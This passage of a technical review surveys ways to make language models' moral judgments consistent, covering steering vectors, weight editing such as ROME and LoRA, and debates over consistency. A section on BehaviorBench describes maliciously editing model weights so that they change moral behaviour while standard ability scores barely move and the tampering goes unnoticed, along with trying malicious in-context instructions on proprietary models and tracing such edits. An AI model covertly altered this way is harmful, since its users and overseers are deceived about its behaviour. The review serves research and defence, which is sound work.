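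They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set, which makes the features easier to interpret. In one model, features related to care separated physical suffering from emotional distress. Steering with the ten features closest to a foundation's vector usually had a larger effect than steering with the vector itself.

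Steering a model on one moral foundation also changed its answers to a questionnaire about personal values and a question about political ideology. In people, concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity is associated with conservatism, and the steered models followed the same pattern. Yu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models have a shared internal structure for these ideas. A vector meant to change judgments about loyalty may therefore also change answers to political questions.

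Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, steered how much a model's verdict changes when a story gains a morally relevant detail, a property closer to consistency. They started from dilemmas about breaking one of Gert's rules, then stated the benefits of breaking it, described the suffering that would relieve, or replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. Across 22 models, most of the resulting shifts made the rule-breaking option 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. A survey of 132 people found shifts of similar size, but people responded most to close relationships, while most models responded most to stated benefits.

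To build the steering vector, Sauter and Schirmer subtracted the hidden state for each original story from the hidden state for its changed version. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to stories in which the change had made the model more willing to break the rule. They multiplied the vector by a coefficient, α, added it to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, the only model they steered, and rescaled each hidden state to its original length. On 32 new stories, positive values of α increased the average effect of the added detail. Increasingly negative values reduced the effect to zero and then reversed it, so the detail made the model less willing to break the rule. Scores on general tests fell by 1 to 3 percentage points.

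The strongest steering was more effective than written instructions to ignore or emphasize the detail in most comparisons. The exception was muting stated benefits, where the instruction had the larger effect. Developers can also adjust the strength of steering gradually, which they can't do with an instruction.

Individual judgments can change even when the average effect is zero. For example, the detail could raise the probability of breaking the rule by 20 points in one story and lower it by 20 in another. The edit was applied only to the changed stories, not to the originals they were compared with. In everyday use, a developer would need to either detect which prompts contain such details or steer every prompt. Steering both versions of a story could shift both verdicts and leave much of the gap between them.

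Whether a model should be less sensitive to a detail depends on the detail, as in the earlier example of killing a bear to save a child. Sauter and Schirmer leave open how sensitive a model should be but suggest the answer may differ between a legal system and a personal assistant.

### Steering towards an ethical framework

A developer might try to make a model's moral judgments more consistent by steering it towards one ethical framework. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) did this in *Where Paths Split*. In each layer of a model, attention heads gather information from the text, and a feed-forward network with thousands of units then processes it. To find where reasoning about duties and reasoning about outcomes seem to separate, Yuan and colleagues first looked for layers in which the same heads predicted both deontological and utilitarian labels, but different feed-forward units were associated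 with the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism". Blocking the signal from the shared heads to one framework's units should favour the other framework.

They tested this on 495 summaries of dilemmas from Reddit. The table gives the average probability that a response names utilitarianism rather than deontology.

| Model | No intervention | Deontological path blocked | Utilitarian path blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
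| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Vicuna 7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 58% | 89% | 16% |

Five of the six changes were in the intended direction. The exception was in Vicuna, where blocking the deontological path made the model less likely to name utilitarianism instead of more likely.

The second stage lets a user request a mixture, such as 70% utilitarian and 30% deontological. Yuan and colleagues found a utilitarian direction u and a deontological direction d at each branching layer. Let q_U and q_D be the requested shares, k a scaling constant and a = d − u. The edit is the smallest change to h that makes the readings along the two directions match the request:

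Δh = [(1/k) log(q_D/q_U) − a·h] / |a|² × a

Suppose that k = 1, u = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1), and the user asks for equal shares, so the logarithm is zero. If h = (3, 1), the edit adds (−1, 1) and gives (2, 2). If h = (0, 5), it adds (2.5, −2.5) and gives (2.5, 2.5). The two readings end up equal in both cases. Unlike adding a fixed vector, this edit adapts to each hidden state and corrects a state that already leans too far in one direction.

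Across 11 requested mixtures, the measured share differed from the request by an average of 2.2 percentage points for Llama 2 and 4.7 for Vicuna. When Yuan and colleagues described the mixture in the prompt instead, the average errors were about 15 and 17 points. But the measure only compares the probabilities of "utilitarian" and "deontological" as the next word after "From a", so a response could begin "From a utilitarian perspective" and then argue from duty. The blocking method may encourage this mismatch, because it selects feed-forward units by their association with the frameworks' names. Yuan and colleagues also report a human evaluation that supports the method.

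Besides the direction for rule or outcome framing, Shi found a second direction for whether the correct answer was "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The readings along the two directions were almost uncorrelated in three models. Even so, adding the framing direction to Qwen2.5-7B also made the model more permissive, raising the probability of "acceptable" on average for both framings and both correct answers.

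Shi then tested ten scenarios in which the rule question and the outcome question had opposite correct answers. Steering raised the number of correct answers to the rule questions from four to seven. It changed no answers to the outcome questions, eight of which the model already got right. Shi argues that a general push towards acceptance would have changed answers to both kinds of question. But Shi also suggests that the model may have been too confident about the outcome questions for steering to change its answers, and in that case a general push could produce the same results. Three changed answers are too few to decide between these explanations.

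### Steady and drifting reasoning

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* describes a more direct attempt at consistency, using a steering vector based on the contrast between steady and drifting reasoning. The researchers had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason about 1,200 scenarios in four steps. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks at each step, and the researchers treated the framework with the most points as dominant.

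The dominant framework changed between consecutive steps 55.4% to 57.7% of the time, depending on the model, and stayed the same throughout only 16.4% to 17.8% of the reasoning sequences. If each step's dominant framework were random, it would change 80% of the time and stay the same throughout less than 1% of sequences, so the reasoning is much steadier than chance. Most steps also mixed several frameworks, with the dominant one typically receiving about 35 of the 100 points.

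Changing frameworks is not clearly a fault. A doctor deciding whether to break a confidence may reasonably consider the duty first and then the consequences. Three human annotators judged 94% of the framework changes they examined to be logically justified. They also rated steady and drifting sequences equally coherent, at about 81 out of 100, though the researchers caution that the scale may have been too crude to detect a difference. Drifting sequences were easier to overturn. When the researchers challenged 40 sequences with three kinds of persuasive argument, the model changed its judgment in 88% of the drifting cases and 68% of the steady ones.

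To steer the two open models towards steadiness, the researchers computed a vector by subtracting the average hidden state of drifting sequences from that of steady ones. This vector may also represent other properties. For example, if steady reasoning is more common on simple cases, part of the vector will represent how simple a case is.

The researchers first estimated the effect without generating any text. They added the vector to saved hidden states at 14 layers and read the altered states with a probe trained to predict the mixture of frameworks. At the best layer, drift fell by 6.7% for Llama and 8.9% for Qwen. These are upper bounds because the rest of the network, which they did not run, might have weakened or undone the change.

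The samples are also small, with each layer's result based on 30 sequences, or 90 transitions between steps. If the percentages are proportions of the original drift rate, steering at the best layers removed only about three or four of roughly 50 framework changes. The best of 14 layers would probably show some improvement by chance even if the vector had no effect.

The researchers then added the vector while the models were writing. They compared the accuracy of steady and drifting reasoning, and measured how steering changed the gap.

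| Model | Accuracy advantage of steady reasoning, unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.3 points | −0.2 points |

Steering appears to widen the advantage in Qwen and erase it in Llama, but the two columns come from different versions of the models. The unsteered models ran in their normal form, while the steered models were compressed to 4 bits per parameter to save memory. Compression alone can change a model's answers. The researchers did not run the compressed models without steering, so the change in the advantage could come from steering, compression or both.

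The changes could also be due to chance. With about 200 steady and 300 drifting sequences per model, the standard error of each gap is around 4.5 percentage points, three times the larger of the two changes. The results are therefore not good evidence that steering affected the value of steady reasoning in either model. It is also unclear that making reasoning steadier would improve accuracy, since the same researchers tried instructing models to keep to one framework and this did not help.

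### The competing-target test

A steering vector can raise a model's score for one ethical framework without being specific to that framework. For example, a Kantian vector might make a model discuss ethics of every kind more explicitly, which would raise both its Kantian and utilitarian scores. A comparison with random vectors would not reveal this. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) therefore compares each vector with one built the same way for a rival framework.

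Let Y_K be the score for how well a response applies Kantian reasoning and Y_U the score for utilitarian reasoning, both between 0 and 1. Let v_K and v_U be the two vectors. The specificity of each vector is the difference between its effect and its rival's effect on the same score:

Spec(K) = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)

Spec(U) = Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K)

Xu and Sun report the average of the two. An invented example shows what this can reveal.

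| | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Kantian vector | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Each vector raises its own score by more than 0.1 compared with no steering, but the specificities are only 0.02 and 0.01, so swapping the vectors would make little difference. Xu and Sun set the smallest useful average at 1/12 (about 0.083), or half a point on their six-point marking scheme.

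They built the vectors for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of 64 situations, they recorded the hidden state after a neutral request for a decision with reasons, and again after a request to apply a defined framework. The difference between the two gave the vector. They then steered the models on eight new situations, and another language model scored the responses for both frameworks. Responses earned credit for reasoning that applied the framework to the situation, but not for just naming it.

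Prompting a model to use one framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, with a separation between 0.74 and 0.98. The steering vectors moved both scores in much the same way. In all three models, their separation fell below the useful margin for every combination of strength and construction method, and the highest upper bound was 0.05. The main result held on 24 further situations.

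The marking has weaknesses. A second language model reached the same overall conclusions, but its Kantian scores correlated only weakly with the first model's, and no human judges checked either. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the marking, however. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced identical responses in 5% to 31% of cases at the higher strength and in 19% to 59% at the lower. In two of the steered models, nearly all of these responses differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed the text in the same way.

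The geometry of the vectors explains the result. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part s and a separating part d:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

If the vectors have equal length and the cosine of the angle between them is c, the part that separates them accounts for (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length. The cosines here were between 0.85 and 0.90, so that part accounted for only 5% to 8%. The shared part closely matched the effect of asking the model to apply an ethical framework without naming one. A request to reason like a Kantian differs from a neutral request mainly in asking for a framework at all, and the vectors mostly captured that difference.

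### Edits that came closer

Xu and Sun also tried stronger and more selective edits, and a few partly succeeded. "Full strength" in the table is the average change that the written instruction makes to the hidden state. The main experiment used at most half that strength.

| What separated the pair | Models | Average specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Main framework vectors, highest strength in the main experiment | all three | 0.00 to 0.03 |
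| Vectors from instructions that only name the framework, full strength | OLMo | 0.12 |
| Framework vectors, double strength | OLMo | 0.14 |
| Framework vectors at three layers at once, full strength | OLMo | 0.16 |
| Framework vectors at a later layer, full strength | Llama | 0.09 |
| Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, double strength | all three | 0.22 to 0.28 |
| Written framework instructions | all three | 0.74 to 0.98 |

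Four pairs of framework vectors reached the margin, but none did so convincingly. In all three OLMo pairs, both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, even though one was meant to raise it. The double-strength and three-layer edits also made some responses less coherent or accurate. In Llama, only the Kantian vector had much effect, and edits at neighbouring layers did not clearly reach the margin.

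The tone vectors are a useful control. They are much less similar to one another than the framework vectors are, with cosines of 0.2 to 0.5, and each one moved responses towards its own tone. Since these vectors passed the test, the failure with ethical frameworks is not a failure of steering in general.

Removing the shared part also helped. At full strength, steering along d alone achieved about a tenth of the separation that prompting did, no more than a random vector achieved. Stronger steering achieved between a quarter and four tenths of it without making the responses too incoherent or inaccurate, while random vectors of similar length achieved at most an eighth. But the second marking model scored these edits lower and gave some of them no credit.

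A further experiment by Xu and Sun suggests why prompting works better. They replaced the hidden state of the prompt's last token, at every layer, with the state it would have had after the full framework instruction. The model then predicted the same next word as it would have with the instruction, but the rest of the response showed at most a tenth of the separation that the instruction produced. With a written instruction, the model's attention heads can return to the instruction's words for every new word of the answer, which they can't do when only the last token's state is edited.

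Xu and Sun present their test partly as a response to the two other 2026 papers on steering ethical reasoning. They object that neither Shi nor Yuan and colleagues used a competing vector as a control, and that counting which framework a response names cannot detect a response that applies both more strongly. Both objections are fair, but they don't refute the calibrated method. Yuan and colleagues chose their directions to reduce the influence of what the frameworks share, edited several layers, and recalculated the edit for every token, while Xu and Sun tested simpler versions of that idea. Running the full method through the competing-target test would show whether it changes the reasoning as well as the label.

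### One vector and two judgments

Even a perfectly specific vector would not make two judgments agree. Suppose that a model agrees with a statement when the score z = w·h + b is positive and disagrees when it is negative. After steering, the score is

z' = w·(h + αv) + b = z + α(w·v)

The added amount, α(w·v), is the same for every statement. In this invented example it is 1.5.

| Statement | Score before | Score after |
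|---|---|---|
| "It is okay to read a partner's messages" | −2 | −0.5 |
| "It is not okay to read a partner's messages" | −1 | +0.5 |
| "It is okay to keep a lost umbrella" | +1 | +2.5 |
| "It is not okay to keep a lost umbrella" | −1 | +0.5 |

Before steering, the model rejects both statements about the messages, which is a contradiction, but is consistent about the umbrella. After steering, it is consistent about the messages but contradicts itself about the umbrella by accepting both statements. A uniform shift can correct a bias that affects most pairs in the same way, such as the small models' tendency to reject both "should" and "should not", but not errors that differ from one pair to the next.

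In real networks, the layers after the edit are not linear, so the same vector can raise a model's agreement with one statement and lower its agreement with the negation. A vector that represented approval of the act itself might do this. Strong steering with that vector could then make every such pair consistent, but only by making the model approve of every act, including murder.

The calibrated edit of Yuan and colleagues has a related limit. It adapts to each text, but it always targets the same mixture of frameworks and never compares one text with another. To enforce a constraint such as "if A is wrong, then B is wrong", an edit would need access to the model's verdict on A while the model was judging B. A program could store earlier verdicts and adjust α until the new one was consistent with them, but it would also need a rule for deciding which of two conflicting verdicts to change,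 as a constraint solver does. None of these steering studies tried this or measured how often a steered model accepts both a moral statement and its negation.

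## Editing a model's weights to change a moral judgment

Weight editing is a small change to a network's parameters, meant to alter one association and leave the rest alone. Unlike steering, it needs no intervention while the model runs, and unlike training on constraints, it can work from a single example. Researchers developed it mainly to update facts, such as which team a footballer plays for. A developer who found two conflicting moral judgments could use it to correct the mistaken one. But other judgments may depend on the corrected one, and if the edit does not update them too, it removes one contradiction and creates several others.

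### How ROME rewrites an association

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats part of a network as a store of keys and values. Each layer's feed-forward network has two matrices. The first turns the hidden state into a longer vector, the key k. The second, W, turns the key into the value, v = Wk. When a model reads "the Space Needle", for example, the key represents the building, and the value carries information about it, such as its location in Seattle.

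To find the layers that matter, Meng and colleagues added random noise to the subject's name in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored one hidden state at a time. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, and most of the effect at that position came from the feed-forward networks of the middle layers.

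An edit has three steps:

1. Average the key for the subject's last token over about 50 short random texts that end with the subject. This gives k\*.
2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model predict the new answer but hardly changes how it completes "[subject] is a".
3. Replace W with Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Many changes to W would make k\* return v\*, and the edit uses C to find the one that disturbs the other stored pairs least. The matrix added to W is rank-one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

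In this invented two-dimensional example, C is the identity matrix and drops out. The first number in each value favours the word "dishonesty" and the second favours "creativity". The rows of W are (1, 1) and (0, 0), so every key with positive numbers leads to "dishonesty". A developer wants "cheating on an exam", with key k\* = (1, 0), to return v\* = (0, 1). It currently returns (1, 0), so Λ = (−1, 1). The added matrix has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the rows of Ŵ are (0, 1) and (1, 0).

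| Text | Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cheating on an exam" | (1, 0) | (1, 0), dishonesty | (0, 1), creativity |
| "Cheating on a school exam" | (0.8, 0.4) | (1.2, 0), dishonesty | (0.4, 0.8), creativity |
| "Copying a classmate's answers" | (0.3, 0.9) | (1.2, 0), dishonesty | (0.9, 0.3), dishonesty |

A basic steering vector adds the same vector to every hidden state. ROME adds Λ multiplied by the overlap between the current key and k\*, so the edit affects other texts only to the extent that their keys resemble k\*. Two descriptions of the same act can have quite different keys.

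Editing worked well for facts. Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert thousands of false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The model then favoured the new answer over the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of cases when the question was rephrased. On questions about similar subjects, it still favoured the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. However, the edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", although the two sentences state the same fact.

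### Adapters, a second model and the prompt

*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices beside them. A layer's output becomes y = Wx + BAx, where B has only r columns and A has r rows. With r = 1, the product BA has the same rank-one form as ROME's change, but training finds A and B, usually in many layers, while ROME calculates its row directly from one subject's key in one layer. A developer can remove the added matrices or, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes, merge them into the network by replacing W with W + BA.

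SERAC, the system in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), stores edits outside the network. A classifier predicts whether a question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a separate "counterfactual model" receives both the question and the edit as input and produces the answer. Otherwise, the original model answers.

In-context editing puts the new judgment in the prompt. One version, IKE, adds three kinds of example: some state the new answer, some apply it to a rephrased question, and some show a similar fact that should stay the same (*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, 2025).

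| Method | What the developer changes | Original weights |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | one matrix in one layer | changed |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | some or all of the weights | changed |
| LoRA | small added matrices | unchanged unless merged |
| SERAC | which model answers | unchanged |
| In-context editing | the prompt | unchanged |

### Moral edits in CounterMoral

Ripa and Davies (2026) compared all five methods on moral judgments in *CounterMoral*. They ran the experiments in 2024, mainly on GPT-2 XL, already an old model. GPT-4 wrote 300 specific actions for each of four ethical frameworks (deontology, care ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism), with about ten variations on each of 30 broad actions. It also wrote a conventional judgment of each action and an unconventional one to replace it. For instance, in one edit, cheating on an exam goes from illustrating "dishonesty" to illustrating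 "creativity". In another, paying for an item that someone left behind goes from showing "generosity" to showing "interference".

Reliability is the rate at which the model gives the new judgment for the original wording. The paraphrase scores measure the same rate on ten prompts that reword the action and ten that reword the verb phrase (the "relation" in the study). The neighbourhood score measures how much an edit changes probabilities for ten other actions that should keep the old judgment, so lower is better. The table shows averages over the four frameworks.

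| Method | Reliability | Action reworded | Relation reworded | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.0005 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.0009 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.0004 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.0000 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.0027 |

ROME made nearly every edit successfully, but the edits carried over to reworded actions only about a quarter of the time. Ripa and Davies attribute the low rate to the key. They treated the action as the subject and took the key from its last token. Changing "is seen as" to "is regarded as" leaves the action and its key unchanged, but changing "stealing from a store" to "shoplifting from a retail outlet" produces a new key. Actions have no fixed names, whereas the subject of a factual edit is usually a name, such as Pierre Curie, which tends to stay the same when the sentence is reworded.

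As a result, the model loses invariance. Before a ROME edit, a model can associate both descriptions of the theft with crime. Afterwards, it may associate one with "social rebellion" and the other still with crime. The problem was smaller with a larger model, but it remained. On the broad actions, ROME's score for reworded actions was 0.47 with Llama 2 7B and 0.30 with GPT-2 XL. When Ripa and Davies made 300 edits at once with MEMIT, an extension of ROME for multiple edits, reliability was 0.93 but the score for reworded actions was 0.26.

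Ripa and Davies suggest that moral reasoning may be spread across a network's parameters more widely than facts are, which would explain why LoRA did better. The results do not establish this, because ROME's low score may come from the choice of subject, and a merged LoRA adapter is itself a change to the weights. The comparison with fine-tuning is also doubtful. The fine-tuning baseline used one layer and default settings and often failed to install the edit, whereas two similar baselines in Meng and colleagues' factual tests installed at least 92% of edits.

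### Why the near-zero side effects say little

The neighbourhood score is the absolute change in the probability of a judgment word. Most single words are unlikely continuations of a sentence, so even a large relative change in their probability produces a small score. If an edit made "creativity" 20 times as likely after an unrelated action, raising its probability from 0.0001 to 0.002, the score would be 0.0019.

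The results fit this explanation. Ripa and Davies compared the probabilities the unedited model gave to the conventional and new judgments. The difference was clearest for utilitarianism and close to zero for care ethics and virtue ethics, which suggests that for those two, neither the conventional word nor the new one was likely to begin with. The neighbourhood scores were also highest for utilitarianism, and almost exactly zero for care and virtue ethics with every method. Ripa and Davies had first measured whether the model's answers changed, but this gave identical results for every method. They acknowledge that their tests of side effects are limited.

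### What follows from an edited judgment

CounterMoral tests rewordings and neighbouring actions, but not implications. Some of its edits need not have implications, because the old and new descriptions are compatible. Funding wildlife conservation can protect both biodiversity and tourism, and cheating can be both dishonest and creative, so a model that switches from one description to the other has not reversed a judgment.

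An edit that reverses a verdict is different. Suppose a model consistently holds these four judgments, and a developer changes the first to "acceptable":

- Cheating on an exam is always wrong.
- Copying a classmate's answers in an exam is wrong.
- A student who cheated has something to apologize for.
- It is false that cheating on an exam is acceptable.

If the other three judgments stay the same, the last directly contradicts the edited one. The second also conflicts with it if "acceptable" covers every kind of cheating, and so does the third if people need to apologize only for wrongs. The edit has made a consistent model inconsistent, even if it corrected a mistaken judgment and so improved the model's validity on that question.

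No published test appears to measure whether editing one moral judgment also changes the judgments that follow from it, but several tests measure this for facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of several thousand factual edits. For example, if an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also treat him as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. The evaluation included only edits that had succeeded and related questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Methods that change weights still averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy on the related questions.

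| Test on GPT-2 XL after an edit | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow by a logical rule | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Edited fact combined with a fact about the new answer | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Edited fact combined with a fact about another subject | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Other facts about the subject that should not change | 37.6% | 39.1% |

The edits also destroyed knowledge they should not have changed (last row). When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on GPT-2, the model had kept its old answer in only 27% of them. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer.

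Accuracy was much higher for aliases, at least 86.8% for every model and method. An edit about the singer Prince usually carried over to "Prince Roger Nelson". Success with aliases is therefore weak evidence that an edit reaches its logical consequences. Well-known subjects were especially hard. With the model GPT-J, ROME got 53.8% of logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, which tend to have more facts connected to them. If moral judgments behave the same way, edits about much-discussed acts such as lying would be the hardest to extend to their consequences.

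Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best, beating ROME by 29 percentage points on average with the first LLaMA model. The model can then reason from the statement as it would from any other text, but the effect lasts only while the statement is in the prompt.

Newer editing methods have not solved the problem. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested ROME, MEMIT and three newer methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did, but 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same also changed. Their own method plans the edit together with its consequences and rejects edits that look too risky. It improves both kinds of result by at least 7%. It generates the consequences from logical rules about facts. A moral version would need rules such as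 "if an act is wrong, those who did it owe an apology", which someone would have to write and defend, as with a solver's constraints.

### Comparing an edited model with a rational agent

Cohen and colleagues tested consequences that follow with certainty. Many beliefs only make others more or less likely, and Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) examined these in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. They invented a world in which some facts depend on others, so that where people studied affects their likely occupation, and trained a small language model (83 million parameters) on sentences about it. They also fitted a Bayesian model, which calculates how strongly a rational agent should believe each sentence after learning something new. Then they edited the language model with rank-one LoRA and compared it with the Bayesian model.

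The edits always succeeded on the edited sentence. But when the new fact should have changed the answer to a second question, accuracy on that question fell from 97% to 1%. For example, an edit could move a person in this world to a different university without changing the model's answer about their likely occupation.

The language model also broke basic rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to one. The average error on that rule was 0.22 before editing and 0.23 after. For sentences ending in "is true" or "is false", the error grew from 0.40 to 0.52. Hase and colleagues note that a larger model might do better, since theirs lacked some elementary logical skills. LoRA was the best method in CounterMoral at extending edits to new wordings, but in Hase and colleagues' study a version of it almost never extended edits to their consequences.

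Hase and colleagues list 12 unsolved problems with the idea of editing beliefs, and several are harder in ethics. One is that a new fact can be compatible with many worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it isn't clear whether both should become American, Canadian or something else. Likewise, an edit from "lying is always wrong" to "lying is sometimes acceptable" leaves open which lies are acceptable, and a utilitarian and a Kantian would fill in the answer differently. In the invented world, the Bayesian model settles such questions because the researchers decided how the facts depend on each other, but there is no agreed account of how moral judgments depend on each other.

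Another problem is that a model may not have a single set of beliefs to edit. It learned from many authors and may express different views depending on the context. An edit might therefore change the verdict in one kind of conversation but not in others.

### Editing a priority instead of a verdict

If a model computes related judgments from a shared component, editing that component would affect them all. Ji (2026) tested this in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* with small models built for the purpose. Each model chooses between two workshops. A text reader extracts how many people each workshop would serve and whether the organizers made no promise, an ordinary promise or a formal pledge to run it. The model then scores each workshop as n + w, where n is the number of people and w is a weight for the commitment.

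Training had produced weights of about 12 for a promise and 24 for a pledge, so the model almost always chose the option with a commitment. Ji changed the weights to 2.5 and 4.5. A promised workshop for three people then scores 5.5, which beats an unpromised one for five but loses to one for six. A pledged workshop for three scores 7.5, so it beats an unpromised one for six but loses to one for eight. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which the model made the intended choice whichever option was listed first, averaged over six models.

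| Edit | Promise kept, gap of 1–2 people | Promise overridden, gap of 3–6 | Pledge kept, gap of 1–4 | Pledge overridden, gap of 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 8.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Both weights changed | 91.7 | 100 | 100 | 83.3 |
| Always answer with the larger group | 0 | 100 | 16.7 | 83.3 |
| Random change of the same size | 56.7 | 47.5 | 97.9 | 6.7 |

Editing two numbers changed many related verdicts together. The remaining failures with pledges came from the text reader, which sometimes read a room number as the number of people. The third row shows why a test needs cases in which the verdict should stay the same. If Ji had tested only large gaps, a crude edit that ignores promises altogether would have looked just as good.

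Even this edit created a new inconsistency. The two weights differ by exactly 2, so a pledged workshop ties with a promised one that serves two more people. The model breaks ties in favour of the first option, so its choice in these cases came to depend on the order of the options. Weights of 2.5 and 4.6 would have avoided the ties.

The method works because Ji built the models with a separate, visible weight for each commitment. Nobody has shown that a general language model has such a weight for promises, and Ji leaves open whether someone editing the model could find one.

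### Edits that spread too far

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested moral edits on more capable models in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, has 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets. Some edits change the model's verdict on an act, and others change what it would do in a situation, such as whether a student would share credit for a group project or exaggerate their own part. The researchers edited nine open-weight models in both benevolent and malicious directions, and ROME and a form of fine-tuning were highly effective in both.

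A single edit could also shift a model's accuracy across many other moral scenarios. This is compatible with the finding that edits rarely reach their consequences, because an edit can fail to change the judgments that follow from it and still change unrelated ones, as the tests on GPT-J found for facts. Someone who edits the verdict on the group project would want the model to change its judgment of taking credit for a colleague's report, but not of euthanasia. An overall accuracy score does not distinguish the wanted change from the unwanted one. The broad shifts are another reason to doubt the near-zero side effects that CounterMoral reported, although the two studies used different models.

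A company that downloads a maliciously edited model may not notice the edits if it runs only standard tests of ability. After malicious ROME edits, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 61.8% on a set of yes/no knowledge questions and from 85.2% to 84.6% on a language inference test.

Outsiders cannot edit the weights of proprietary models, so Huang, Tan and colleagues tried in-context editing on 20 of them. Benevolent instructions worked much better than malicious ones, and newer models such as Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o3 resisted malicious instructions better than Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o did. All of these models are now several generations old. The 2026 publications do not test current models either, since CounterMoral used even older models and Ji used purpose-built ones.

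CounterMoral's edits mostly replace sensible judgments with odd ones. Ripa and Davies defend this as a demanding test, arguing that if editing can move a model away from conventional morality, it should also be able to make the changes developers want. But Hase and colleagues cite earlier evidence that inserting falsehoods into a model is easier than correcting its errors. If that holds for morality too, editing would repair mistaken judgments less well than these results suggest, and it would be easier to misuse editing than to make such repairs.

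ROME's simple mathematical form makes its edits somewhat easier for defenders to trace. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how defenders can use the rank-one change to identify which layer someone edited, and the edited matrix to identify which kind of relation they changed. A merged LoRA adapter that alters many layers would leave a different pattern, so a detector built for ROME might miss it.

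## Whether more consistent judgments are better judgments

The remedies described so far are based on the assumption that a model with fewer contradictions is better. Strong arguments support this assumption, but philosophers have also given reasons to limit it. Two research teams tested the assumption in 2026, one by training a model to argue well and the other by making models keep to a single ethical framework.

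### The case for consistency

One argument for consistency is that like cases should be treated alike. If a model tells one nurse that she may read a relative's medical file and tells another that she may not, their situations should differ in some morally relevant way. If the nurses only worded the question differently, one of them received worse advice for no good reason.

A second argument is that contradictions reveal errors. Suppose each question has two options, exactly one of them right, and a model answers it twice, once with the options in each order. When the two answers disagree, one of them is wrong, so if a model's answers disagree on 14% of questions, at least 7% of its answers are wrong. Making those pairs consistent without changing the others could raise or lower accuracy by at most 7 percentage points, depending on how many pairs become right.

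Consistency also matters more for a model than for a person. People contradict themselves because of emotion, self-interest and distorted thinking, and others often excuse them. Fraser and colleagues doubt that the same excuses apply to software, and quote a critic of automated ethics, Abby Jaques: "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." In their tests, Delphi rejected every statement that harming someone can be right for the greater good. Yet it approved of diverting a runaway streetcar to kill one worker instead of five, but disapproved of pushing a man off a bridge to stop the streetcar. Many people share this mixture of views, but an organization that relied on Delphi would apply those views to everyone without having chosen them.

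Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (*Beyond Verdicts*, 2026) add that people can cooperate more easily with an agent if they can predict how it responds to moral reasons. They want a model to treat morally similar situations consistently, but also to keep its verdicts within reasonable bounds, justify them and make only understandable mistakes. They surveyed 69 evaluations of language models, of which 28 measured consistency and only 10 checked whether verdicts were reasonable.

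The argument about policy also shows a downside of consistency. If a model consistently says that employers may ask applicants about pregnancy, all applicants suffer from its mistake, rather than only some of them as when it wavers.

### Duties that conflict without contradiction

Some conflicts between moral requirements are not contradictions. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that a set of rules is consistent if there is at least one possible world in which people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* (2002) calls this definition plausible.

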